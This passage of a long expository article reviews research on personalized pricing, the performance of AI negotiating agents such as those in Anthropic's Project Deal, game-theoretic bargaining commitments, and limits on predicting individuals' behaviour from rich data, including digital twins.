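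ZipRecruiter then tried personalized prices on new customers, with the cap in place. It earned $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 from a single price of $249 and $22.57 from the original $99. The advantage over the $249 price was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). Whether customers gained also depends on the comparison, since most would pay less than $327 but ZipRecruiter never charged anyone less than the original $99.

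Dubé and Misra also simulated ZipRecruiter using only some of the details. Customers always did worse than with the best single price. In several cases they did even worse than when the company used all of them, so a rule that limits a seller's data doesn't necessarily help buyers.

In *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* (Microeconomic Insights), the economist Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues summarize a simulation of taxi prices in Prague in which most riders gained from personalized pricing. On the platform Liftago, drivers bid for each ride and the rider chooses among the bids. The economists used 1.9 million ride requests to estimate how much each rider minded paying and waiting, then simulated a platform that set the prices itself. Compared with charging all riders the same price for a given trip, personalized prices would raise the platform's profit by about 8% and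 leave 62.5% of riders better off. But riders' average surplus would fall by 2 to 3%, and those who minded both paying and waiting least would lose about half of theirs.

The power to set prices mattered much more than the personal data. If Liftago replaced the drivers' bids with its own price for each trip, the same for every rider, its profit would nearly triple and riders would lose about a third of their surplus.

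In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acknowledged that it is unclear how many companies personalize prices. From the limited research available, the agency concluded that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to gain as the methods become more sophisticated. The FTC can't ban the practice outright, but it proposed that sellers disclose personalized prices, and the data behind them, wherever shoppers would reasonably expect everyone to see the same price.

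In January 2025, FTC staff reported that companies that supply pricing tools had access to a wide range of consumer data. Alston Privacy, a legal blog, noted after the August proposal that the full report had still not appeared. On October 28, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide detailed information about their use of personalized pricing.

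### Stronger and weaker agents in the same market

A ZipRecruiter customer could only accept the price or leave. When both sides can haggle, the result also depends on how well each side bargains. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who let its AI model Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without checking back with anyone.

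Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals totaling just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. The participants didn't know until the end which market was real or how the four differed.

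For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. One seller's agent sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when the agent was Opus and $38 when it was Haiku. Anthropic warns that these estimates might overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

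The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their loss. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. With so few people, that split could easily be chance. A loss of a few dollars on second-hand goods is also easy to overlook, particularly in a trade with a colleague.

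Project Deal varied the agents' general capability, not just their ability to model each other. Opus may have been better at predicting the other agents, but it may also have written better advertisements or chosen better opening prices. When it sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same stone and came down to $35. The different opening prices could explain most of that gap, and an agent can ask for more without knowing anything about a particular buyer.

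An accurate model can also be useless if the agent doesn't know how to use it. One agent judged its owner's taste correctly but bought him the same snowboard he already had.

### Knowing the other side's priorities

An experiment that isolates the value of knowing the other side has to change what an agent knows while keeping its capability fixed. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce did this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026). They had two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The copies bargained over ten terms, including price, model, color, warranty and delivery date, and each had its own randomly drawn priorities.

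In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice on how to exploit it, such as demanding something in return for whatever the other side needed most. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination and scored each agent's result from 0 (equal to walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations that failed |
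|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| **Buyer only** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| **Seller only** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its margin of statistical error, but the seller's loss is small enough that it could be chance. The scores seem to leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counted as 0, the informed seller's loss would grow to about 0.07 and the buyer's gain would disappear. Either way, having the list didn't raise the sellers' scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's score again rose, by 0.070, and the informed seller's fell by 0.016.

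The agents did understand the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract the agents' beliefs about each other from their written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct. One buyer identified the seller's three main priorities before either side made an offer.

But the agents gave things away without getting much back. When an agent changed its offer to suit the other side, it usually gained nothing on its own main priorities in the same offer. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its way in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a meaningfully higher price in return. The final price depended heavily on the first price either side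 proposed, and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. The ruby in Project Deal therefore seems even weaker as evidence of good modeling.

In a further test, before each offer both agents had to write down something to concede and something to demand in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. The individual trades made sense, but they didn't form a coherent plan. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

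Some older models even revealed the lowest price they would accept. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000, but two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. With three of the four models, the seller often disclosed its minimum early, against its instructions. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models are weak evidence for that.

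### Creating value and dividing it

Liang and Xu (2026) found a different result with a wider range of models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 per unit, and the buyer can resell it for $60. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each offer specifies a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40).

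In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| Models | Share of the possible gains they achieved | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max** | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| **Middle: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B** | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| **Baseline: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B** | 91.0% | 19.2% |

More capable models therefore created more value and made fewer loss-making deals. Almost all of the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason at length before answering.

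Overall, buyers accepted a loss more often than sellers (5.1% against 1.4%), even though buyers had better information. A seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, while a buyer has to work out how many units it can expect to sell. A buyer who knows the demand can still get this calculation wrong and accept a deal that loses money.

Capability also helped an agent get a larger share when both models came from the same company. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the gains when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept about 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer before agreeing. This fits the results of Project Deal, which also compared two models from one company.

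The pattern did not hold between companies. Qwen3-Max achieved slightly more of the possible gains than GPT-5.2 when each played itself, but it was the weakest seller when the flagships played each other, keeping only 27% of the gains, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. Liang and Xu conclude that a more capable model has no advantage across companies. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they never paired one company's flagship with another company's weaker model. A large enough difference in capability might still decide who gets more.

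### When knowledge pays

These results are compatible if knowing the other side helps only an agent that is able and inclined to use the knowledge for its own gain. Suppose a seller would accept $60 for an item and learns that the buyer would pay up to $100. A seller who asks for $99 and refuses to move can gain $39, as long as the buyer believes the refusal. A seller who thinks $80 is fair gains $20, which it might have gained without knowing the buyer's limit. A seller who mainly wants to close the deal may use the knowledge to find an offer the buyer will like, and end up with less than a seller who didn't know the limit and opened at $90.

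ZipRecruiter's pricing program could profit because its only purpose was to calculate the price that would earn the most, and customers couldn't haggle. The informed sellers in the car negotiations had an accurate list of priorities but rarely used it to make demands. Their prompt also gave them competing goals, telling them to keep as much as possible for themselves but stressing that making a deal was important.

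Some of the evidence suggests that the agents lacked ability. They couldn't coordinate their trades over several turns, even when they had to write each trade down. In the supply-chain study, a buyer with high demand could gain by pretending that demand was low. Some buyers tried this, but no more often when they stood to gain the most.

Other evidence suggests that disposition affects who gets the better deal. The same Qwen model tended to resist the other side's wishes as a buyer and accommodate them as a seller. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself over the supply contract, the buyer took 91% of the gains, although both sides were equally capable. The buyer's private knowledge of demand can't fully explain this, because the less informed seller got 62% when GPT-5.2 played itself under the same conditions.

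One possible cause is that companies train their models to be helpful, which might make them too eager to please. But Liang and Xu point out that the companies' models don't all lean the same way, as they should if all the companies' training had the same effect.

A user may be able to change an agent's disposition, but asking it to bargain harder may not get the user a better deal. In Project Deal, some people told their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices these people had set in their interviews. Their agents also didn't pay less when buying.

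A more specific instruction worked better in the supply-chain study, where Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose from every round of delay. Buyers got 71% of the gains when they lost little by waiting and the seller lost a lot, and 40% when the reverse was true. In theory, if both sides had been fully rational, buyers would have got about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second. So even when the agents knew that the other side was in a hurry, they used only part of that advantage.

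None of these studies gave stronger and weaker models the same information about the other side and measured how much each gained from it. The car negotiations used models from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. If the informed sellers mainly lacked the ability to plan over several turns, newer models may already benefit from the same list of priorities. If the sellers were mainly too accommodating, greater capability alone might not help.

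## When does the less capable bargainer gain from ignorance or self-binding?

A bargainer can gain from being unable to concede, even if the other side predicts its behavior perfectly. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows her limit, he won't believe her when she says she will pay only $16,000. She can make it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party that she will forfeit $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000. The house would then cost her $22,000 at a price of $17,000, so she would refuse. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, he has to sell at that price.

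The seller gives in because he correctly predicts that the buyer won't, so she hasn't deceived anybody. A seller who didn't understand the bet might hold out for $18,000, and then neither would gain anything. Schelling concludes that intelligence and skill in debate are not always advantages in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. In effect, the bet lets the buyer name a final price, as ZipRecruiter did.

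Schelling's other examples are less artificial. Union officials may convince their members that the company can afford a $2 wage, and would then lose their positions if they settled for $1.60. Government negotiators can point to a law that fixes their position and a legislature that won't meet again in time to change it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls continually seeing the idea in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, but he admits that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic deliberately. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresents the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam that he uses to justify his approach.

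### What a commitment needs

The commitment works only if the other side knows about it. If the seller never hears of the bet, he has no reason to come down to $16,000, and the buyer has only given up her freedom to pay more.

The other side also has to believe that the commitment will hold, and the seller could get the bet cancelled by offering the third party $100 to cancel it and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing at that price, so he should accept. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. The buyer could also send an agent who has no authority to pay more and can't contact her before the deadline.

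Finally, the bargainer has to commit before the other side does. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If the seller is the first to say "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer can only pay or leave. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then no sale is possible.

This risk can use up most of the gains from a deal. Take the earlier sale in which the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay $100. Suppose each side must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to stay flexible or bind itself to taking $35 of the $40:

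| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer binds herself |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller stays flexible** | $20 each | seller $5, buyer $35 |
| **Seller binds himself** | seller $35, buyer $5 | no deal |

In the equilibrium where both sides use the same strategy, each binds itself with probability ¾. About 56% of deals then fail (¾ × ¾), and each side averages $8.75 instead of $20.

A bargainer can also commit to demanding too much. If the seller of the house won't take less than $17,000, the buyer's bet rules out a sale that both wanted. A bargainer with a poor model of the other side is more likely to make this mistake, so it still needs to know something about its opponent before binding itself.

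### The paradox of omniscience

The table above is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Brams (1983), in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, uses Chicken as another example of a game in which perfect foresight is a handicap. One driver is a being who foresees the other's choice, and the other is an ordinary person who knows this. Each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

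| | Person swerves | Person drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Being swerves** | being 3, person 3 | being 2, person 4 |
| **Being drives straight** | being 4, person 2 | being 1, person 1 |

If the person drives straight, the being foresees it and can only choose between swerving, which it ranks 2, and crashing, which it ranks 1. It swerves, and the person gets the best outcome. If the person swerved, the being would foresee that too and drive straight. The person can work this out knowing only that the being foresees choices and would rather swerve than crash. The person doesn't have to announce the choice, because the being already foresees it.

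Brams counts 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. Six of them, including Chicken, have this paradox. In two others, the person can force an outcome that the person ranks higher than the being does, but both would prefer another outcome.

The same reasoning applies to imperfect foresight. Suppose the being predicts the person correctly with probability q and best-responds to its prediction. If we treat the ranks as amounts of money, driving straight earns the person 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average, and swerving earns 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q. Driving straight is better whenever q is above ½, so the being is vulnerable if it predicts better than chance. When a crash is worse, the being has to predict more accurately for driving straight to be the better choice. If a crash costs the person 100, q has to be above about 98%.

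Brams's own way out is to let the players take turns changing their choices until the player whose turn it is prefers to stop. Suppose both start by swerving, and the person then switches to driving straight:

1. The being also switches to driving straight, which puts both in the worst outcome.
2. The person now does better to swerve, moving from 1 to 2.
3. The being has its best outcome and stops.

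The person ends up with 2 instead of 3, so they have no reason to switch. The same argument applies to the being, so both keep swerving.

This works only if the players can reach the worst outcome and then leave it, as they can with a strike or a trade war but not with a car crash. In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, in which each player chooses a strategy once.

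### Simple players that can't reconsider

The person in Chicken wins by sticking to a choice, which a simple machine does automatically. Game theorists often represent such a player as a finite automaton. As Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, an automaton has a finite number of states, which is its size. Its current state determines what it does, and its next state depends on the current one and on what the other players do.

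Gilboa and Samet's *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989) studies repeated games between an automaton and an opponent with unlimited reasoning ability. The opponent has a dominant strategy, one that does best whichever automaton it faces, which is essentially to learn how the automaton works and then best-respond. This requires that the automaton can get from any state to any other, so that nothing the opponent tries while learning does permanent harm. But whoever chooses the automaton can foresee this strategy, and in some games can "blackmail" the opponent by choosing an automaton to which the best response is to give in.

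The prisoner's dilemma shows how. In the version that Fortnow and Whang use in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Three states are enough for blackmail:

| State | Automaton's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
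|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (start)** | defect | 2 | 1 |
| **2** | cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| **3** | defect | 1 | 3 |

An opponent that always cooperates alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5, while the automaton averages 3.5. If the opponent defects whenever the automaton cooperates, it gets 4 but must then cooperate in state 3 for a payoff of 0, so it averages (0 + 4 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.33. If it always defects, it gets 1. Its best response is therefore to always cooperate, although it would get 3 if both sides cooperated every round. The automaton does well because its opponent is good at modeling it. An opponent too limited to work out the best response might always defect, and then the automaton would also get only 1.

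But an opponent can't give in to a demand it hasn't discovered. Fortnow and Whang describe automata that cooperate only after the opponent plays a particular sequence of moves. If the automaton has 21 states, finding the sequence can take more than a million rounds.

Blackmail doesn't work in zero-sum games. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unbounded opponent can hold any finite automaton to its guaranteed value. Fortnow and Whang's comparison with matching pennies helps explain why. In that game, an opponent who predicts the automaton's coin wins the same amount whether it shows heads or tails, so the automaton can't reward or punish the opponent. If the automaton doesn't randomize, its opponent can eventually learn to win every round.

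A simple player is much safer if the opponent is also limited. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, considers zero-sum games in which both players must use automata. As both automata grow, the value of the repeated game approaches that of a single round between players without such limits. This holds even if one automaton's size is a polynomial in the other's, such as its cube. Roughly, a player with 100 states can memorize any one of about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 coin flips, and an opponent with 100³, or a million, states can prepare for only a tiny fraction of them. The result applies in the limit, so it doesn't show that any particular small automaton is safe, and it doesn't cover an exponentially larger opponent.

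### A buyer who learns only part of the truth

A bargainer can also gain from strategic ignorance, choosing not to learn something because knowing it would weaken their position. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) ask how much a buyer should learn about an item's value to her. The seller knows how she learns but not what she has learned, and he sets a price that she can only accept or reject.

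Suppose, as in the earlier pricing example, that the item is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to her, and costs the seller nothing to supply. These are the average results:

| What the buyer learns about the item's value | Price | Buyer gains | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| **The exact value** | $50.00 | $12.50 | $25.00 |
| **The best partial information** | $20.37 | $29.63 | $20.37 |

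A buyer who learns nothing expects the item to be worth $50, so the seller charges $50 and takes the whole gain. With the best partial information, her estimate falls between about $20 and $87. Her chance of accepting is 100% at a price of $20.37, 50% at twice that and 25% at four times that, so the seller earns the same on average at all three prices. He then has no reason to charge more than $20.37, and he charges that amount in the outcome that is best for the buyer.

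The buyer accepts this price whatever she has learned, so the information never improves her decision. She sometimes pays more than the item is worth to her. She gains because a fully informed buyer would be more likely to accept $50, which would make that price attractive to the seller.

The advantage disappears if the seller can't see how the buyer learns. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) finds that when learning is very cheap but not free, the buyer ends up with essentially the same partial information. But the price is about $71.50, and she gains only slightly more than $4. A price of $20 wouldn't last, because a buyer who expected it would secretly check whether the item was worth at least that much. At $71.50 she has no reason to check, because her partial information already tells her whether the item is worth more than the price. She would have gained three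 times as much if she had known the exact value from the start.

A seller may also be able to supply the information a buyer lacks. Terstiege and Wasser (2018), in *Buyer-Optimal Robust Information Structures*, show that the buyer can then gain only from ignorance that the seller does not want to correct.

### Experiments on chosen ignorance

People can use strategic ignorance, but they may need practice. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) had 254 people at the University of Copenhagen bargain in pairs over 100 points for 15 rounds, with a new random partner each round. The first player demanded a share, and then the second player did. If the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing.

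A second player who sees a demand for 99 points can only take the last point or wreck the deal. In some sessions, second players could choose in advance not to see the demand. These were their average earnings per round:

| | Second player saw the demand | Second player chose not to see it |
|---|---|---|
| **First player knew which** | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| **First player didn't know** | 33.7 | 21.4 |

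When the first player knew that the second wouldn't look, both players usually demanded 50. First players earned about 46 points either way, because fewer failed deals made up for the smaller demand. When the first player didn't know, second players who refused to look did much worse, since they often demanded about half while the first player demanded about 60.

Fewer than 40% of second players chose visible ignorance in the first round, but more than 85% did by the end. When the first player couldn't tell whether they had looked, looking was the better choice, and most chose it from the start.

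Ignorance can also serve as an excuse. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, ran a one-round ultimatum game with 592 people. The proposer chose between an offer that paid the proposer €6 and one that paid €4. Chance decided whether the €6 offer gave the responder €1 and the other €5, or the reverse. The responder always knew which, and could refuse, leaving both with nothing. The table shows how many responders would accept the offer that gave them €1 and the proposer €6:

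| What the proposer knew | Responders who would accept |
|---|---|
| **Knew the responder's payoffs automatically** | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| **Had no way to know** | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| **Chose to find out** | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| **Chose not to find out** | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| **Tried to find out and succeeded, with a 50% chance of failure** | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| **Didn't know, either by choice or because the attempt failed** | 21 of 31 (68%) |

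Proposers who had no way to know earned €5.69 on average, compared with €5.19 for those who knew automatically. When ignorance was clearly a choice, it made no significant difference to earnings. When ignorance might have been accidental, ignorant proposers earned €5.20 and informed ones €4.83, a significant difference. Some of the groups were very small, so the acceptance rates are rough estimates.

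This is a different advantage from the one in Schelling's house sale. A responder who cared only about money would accept €1 from anybody. Ignorance helped the proposer because people are less willing to punish an unfair offer that might not be deliberate, so it probably wouldn't help against an opponent indifferent to motives. Because the people on both sides of these experiments were of similar ability, the results don't show whether a much less capable bargainer would know when to use ignorance.

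### How a better modeler gets around a commitment

Foresight is a handicap in these games only for a player who has to respond. It becomes an advantage if the better modeler can also move first, because it may see a commitment coming and make its own beforehand. If the being in Chicken can visibly lock its steering wheel before the person chooses, the person has to swerve. Similarly, a seller who expects the buyer to make her bet can first bind himself to a price of $19,000.

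The weaker side is therefore safer if it is bound before the stronger one arrives, which often takes an institution. Schelling mentions police officers with numbered tickets that they can't erase. An officer who writes down the license number before speaking to the driver makes it pointless for the driver to threaten him. A Yale rule similarly protected instructors by denying them the power to change a recorded grade. Some protections, such as legal cooling-off periods, instead stop a buyer from binding herself on the spot.

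A skilled opponent can also talk the weaker side out of its commitment. Schelling describes negotiators who blur what the other side has promised, for instance by showing that a word like "productivity" has several meanings. They may also offer a reinterpretation that lets the other side back down without embarrassment. For example, if a union has sworn to get a certain wage, the company can offer benefits that are hard to convert into a wage. Commitments that rest on a principle are especially vulnerable to these tactics, although Schelling thinks they are usually more convincing than commitments to an arbitrary number. A less capable bargainer probably does better by committing to a condition that an outsider can easily check.

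Even a firm and visible commitment protects only against what it covers, so the deceiver in Alon and colleagues' simulation could still profit by taking amounts too small to set off the receiver's alarm.

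## How well can one person's behavior be predicted from abundant data?

Predictions about a person can look accurate while containing almost nothing specific to that person. Researchers judge such predictions by how closely they match a person's answers across many questions, and by how well they tell people apart on a single question. A predictor can do well on one measure and fail the other. Only the second measures individual-level prediction, which means predicting how one person differs from others.

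Suppose three people rate how much they agree with three statements, from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People should keep their promises** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| **I enjoy jazz** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| **I would like to live abroad** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A predictor that uses only the average answers predicts 9, 5 and 2 for everybody. Its predictions are off by only two thirds of a point on average, and across the three statements they correlate at 0.98 or higher with each person's answers. But they don't show which of the three people likes jazz most. A second predictor predicts that Ana, Ben and Cara will rate jazz 1, 2 and 3. Each prediction is three points too low, but the order is right, so the second predictor is more useful for deciding who should get a spare jazz concert ticket.

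### People disagree with themselves

A person's inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey, and repeated them two weeks later. The two sets of answers matched 79.5% of the time (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*).

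Suppose Ben is asked every day whether he enjoys jazz, and he says "yes" at random 80% of the time. The best prediction is always "yes", which is right 80% of the time. Using one of his earlier answers as the prediction is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A very good predictor could therefore exceed people's agreement with themselves, which researchers often treat as the ceiling on accuracy.

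Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, estimated how well stable information about people could predict the differences between their answers. They used a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, and subtracted the average answer to each question to leave how each person differed from the rest. About 61% of the variance in these differences was stable, so a predictor with all the stable information about each person could explain at most that much. Some of the other 39% might still be predictable from, say, the person's mood that day.

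### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of individual-level prediction. In it, 160 teams of researchers used data on 4,242 families from a study that had followed American children born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The teams saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. These outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job.

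The score was R², the proportion by which predictions reduce the squared error compared with guessing the average for everybody. Guessing the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%.

Complex methods added little, since the best entries did only somewhat better than a simple four-variable model, and many did worse. That model used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or a similar measure, at age 9. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. They all tended to mispredict outcomes for the same families, usually those with unusual results, such as very high or low grades.

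*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports much the same result for hundreds of outcomes, which suggests that the earlier finding was not due to an unlucky selection of six. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and the winning methods again barely beat an extremely simple benchmark.

### Why the children's grades were hard to predict

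For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. They divide prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error arises because children with identical records turn out differently. No method can tell these children apart using the data at hand, though another survey question might. Learning error arises when a method misjudges the average result for children with a given record.

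Some of the causes came after the last survey. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. The study happened to record his grades for that term. He averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a prediction of 3.15, and his grades recovered once his mother banned him from the basement.

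In other cases the survey had missed something or recorded it too coarsely. It missed that an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey described herself as "not very close," the lowest of four options, to her mother, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

These stories are suggestive at best, because people can usually find an explanation once they know how things turned out. The main interviewer didn't know the child's actual or predicted grades, which reduces this problem, but the families knew what had happened to them.

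Lundberg and colleagues also explain why more data may not fix the problem. Adding families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Asking each family more questions reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because fewer families share any given record. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible records than people who have ever lived. The researchers also didn't find, through the interviews, a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

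### life2vec and its critics

In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues argue that people become much more predictable when the data are detailed enough. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a text, with each diagnosis, pay rise or change of address as a sentence. The researchers trained it on day-by-day records of Denmark's six million inhabitants from 2008 to 2015, then had it predict which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years.

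life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and beat the other methods by 11%. It also predicted answers to four personality questions, but it was significantly better than an older kind of neural network on only two of them.

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* gives life2vec's accuracy in predicting mortality as more than 78%, but critics interviewed for the article found that result hard to interpret. Salganik pointed out that few people of this age die within four years, so predicting that everyone will survive is right almost every time. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 people die, and that a test is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It flags 78 people who die and 2,178 who don't, so only about 3.5% of those it flags die. That is three and a half times the usual risk, which an insurer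 could use, but it is a poor guide to whether any one person will die. Michael Ludkovski, a statistician, objected that life2vec predicts whether a person will live or die, whereas an actuary would estimate the risk of death.

Later studies cast doubt on whether such records make lives predictable in general. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) describes attempts to predict who would have a child. One entry worked much like life2vec and was trained on about 19 million life sequences. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026) reports an R² of only 0.013 for age at death, with most predictions between 76 and 82. But that study used basic social and demographic data, so it is a weak test of how well detailed health records could predict age at death.

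### Digital twins

Survey answers should be easier to predict than events years away. A digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. Park and colleagues had an AI system interview each of their 1,052 participants for two hours, then used the interviews to build twins of them.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues tested twins, which are models of individual people, on the General Social Survey. Twins given only an interview with the person had a normalized accuracy of 0.83, and adding survey answers raised it to 0.86. Normalized accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency over two weeks. On economic games, in which people divide or invest real money, it was 0.66. But twins given only demographic facts such as age, sex and race reached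 0.74 on the survey.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are the unnormalized results on the survey:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| **The most common answer to each question** | 59.3% |
| **Twin with demographic facts** | 60.4% |
| **Twin with the interview** | 69.4% |
| **Twin with the interview and other survey answers** | 72.8% |
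| **The person's own answers two weeks later** | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer to every question scores about 75% after dividing by people's own consistency (79.5%), so a normalized score can be high without any individual-level prediction. The best twins did much better, closing two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. They also agreed with their own person more often (73%) than with a twin that had no personal information (64%). The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more.

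The extra information didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everybody. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins played too much like rational players maximizing their earnings.

### A larger test of digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The 1,784 participants had each already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The table gives accuracy, which is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale, and the correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers to the same question.

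| What the twin knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing, with random answers** | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| **Nothing, with a language model's answers** | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| **14 demographic facts** | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| **Over 500 earlier answers** | 0.748 | 0.20 |

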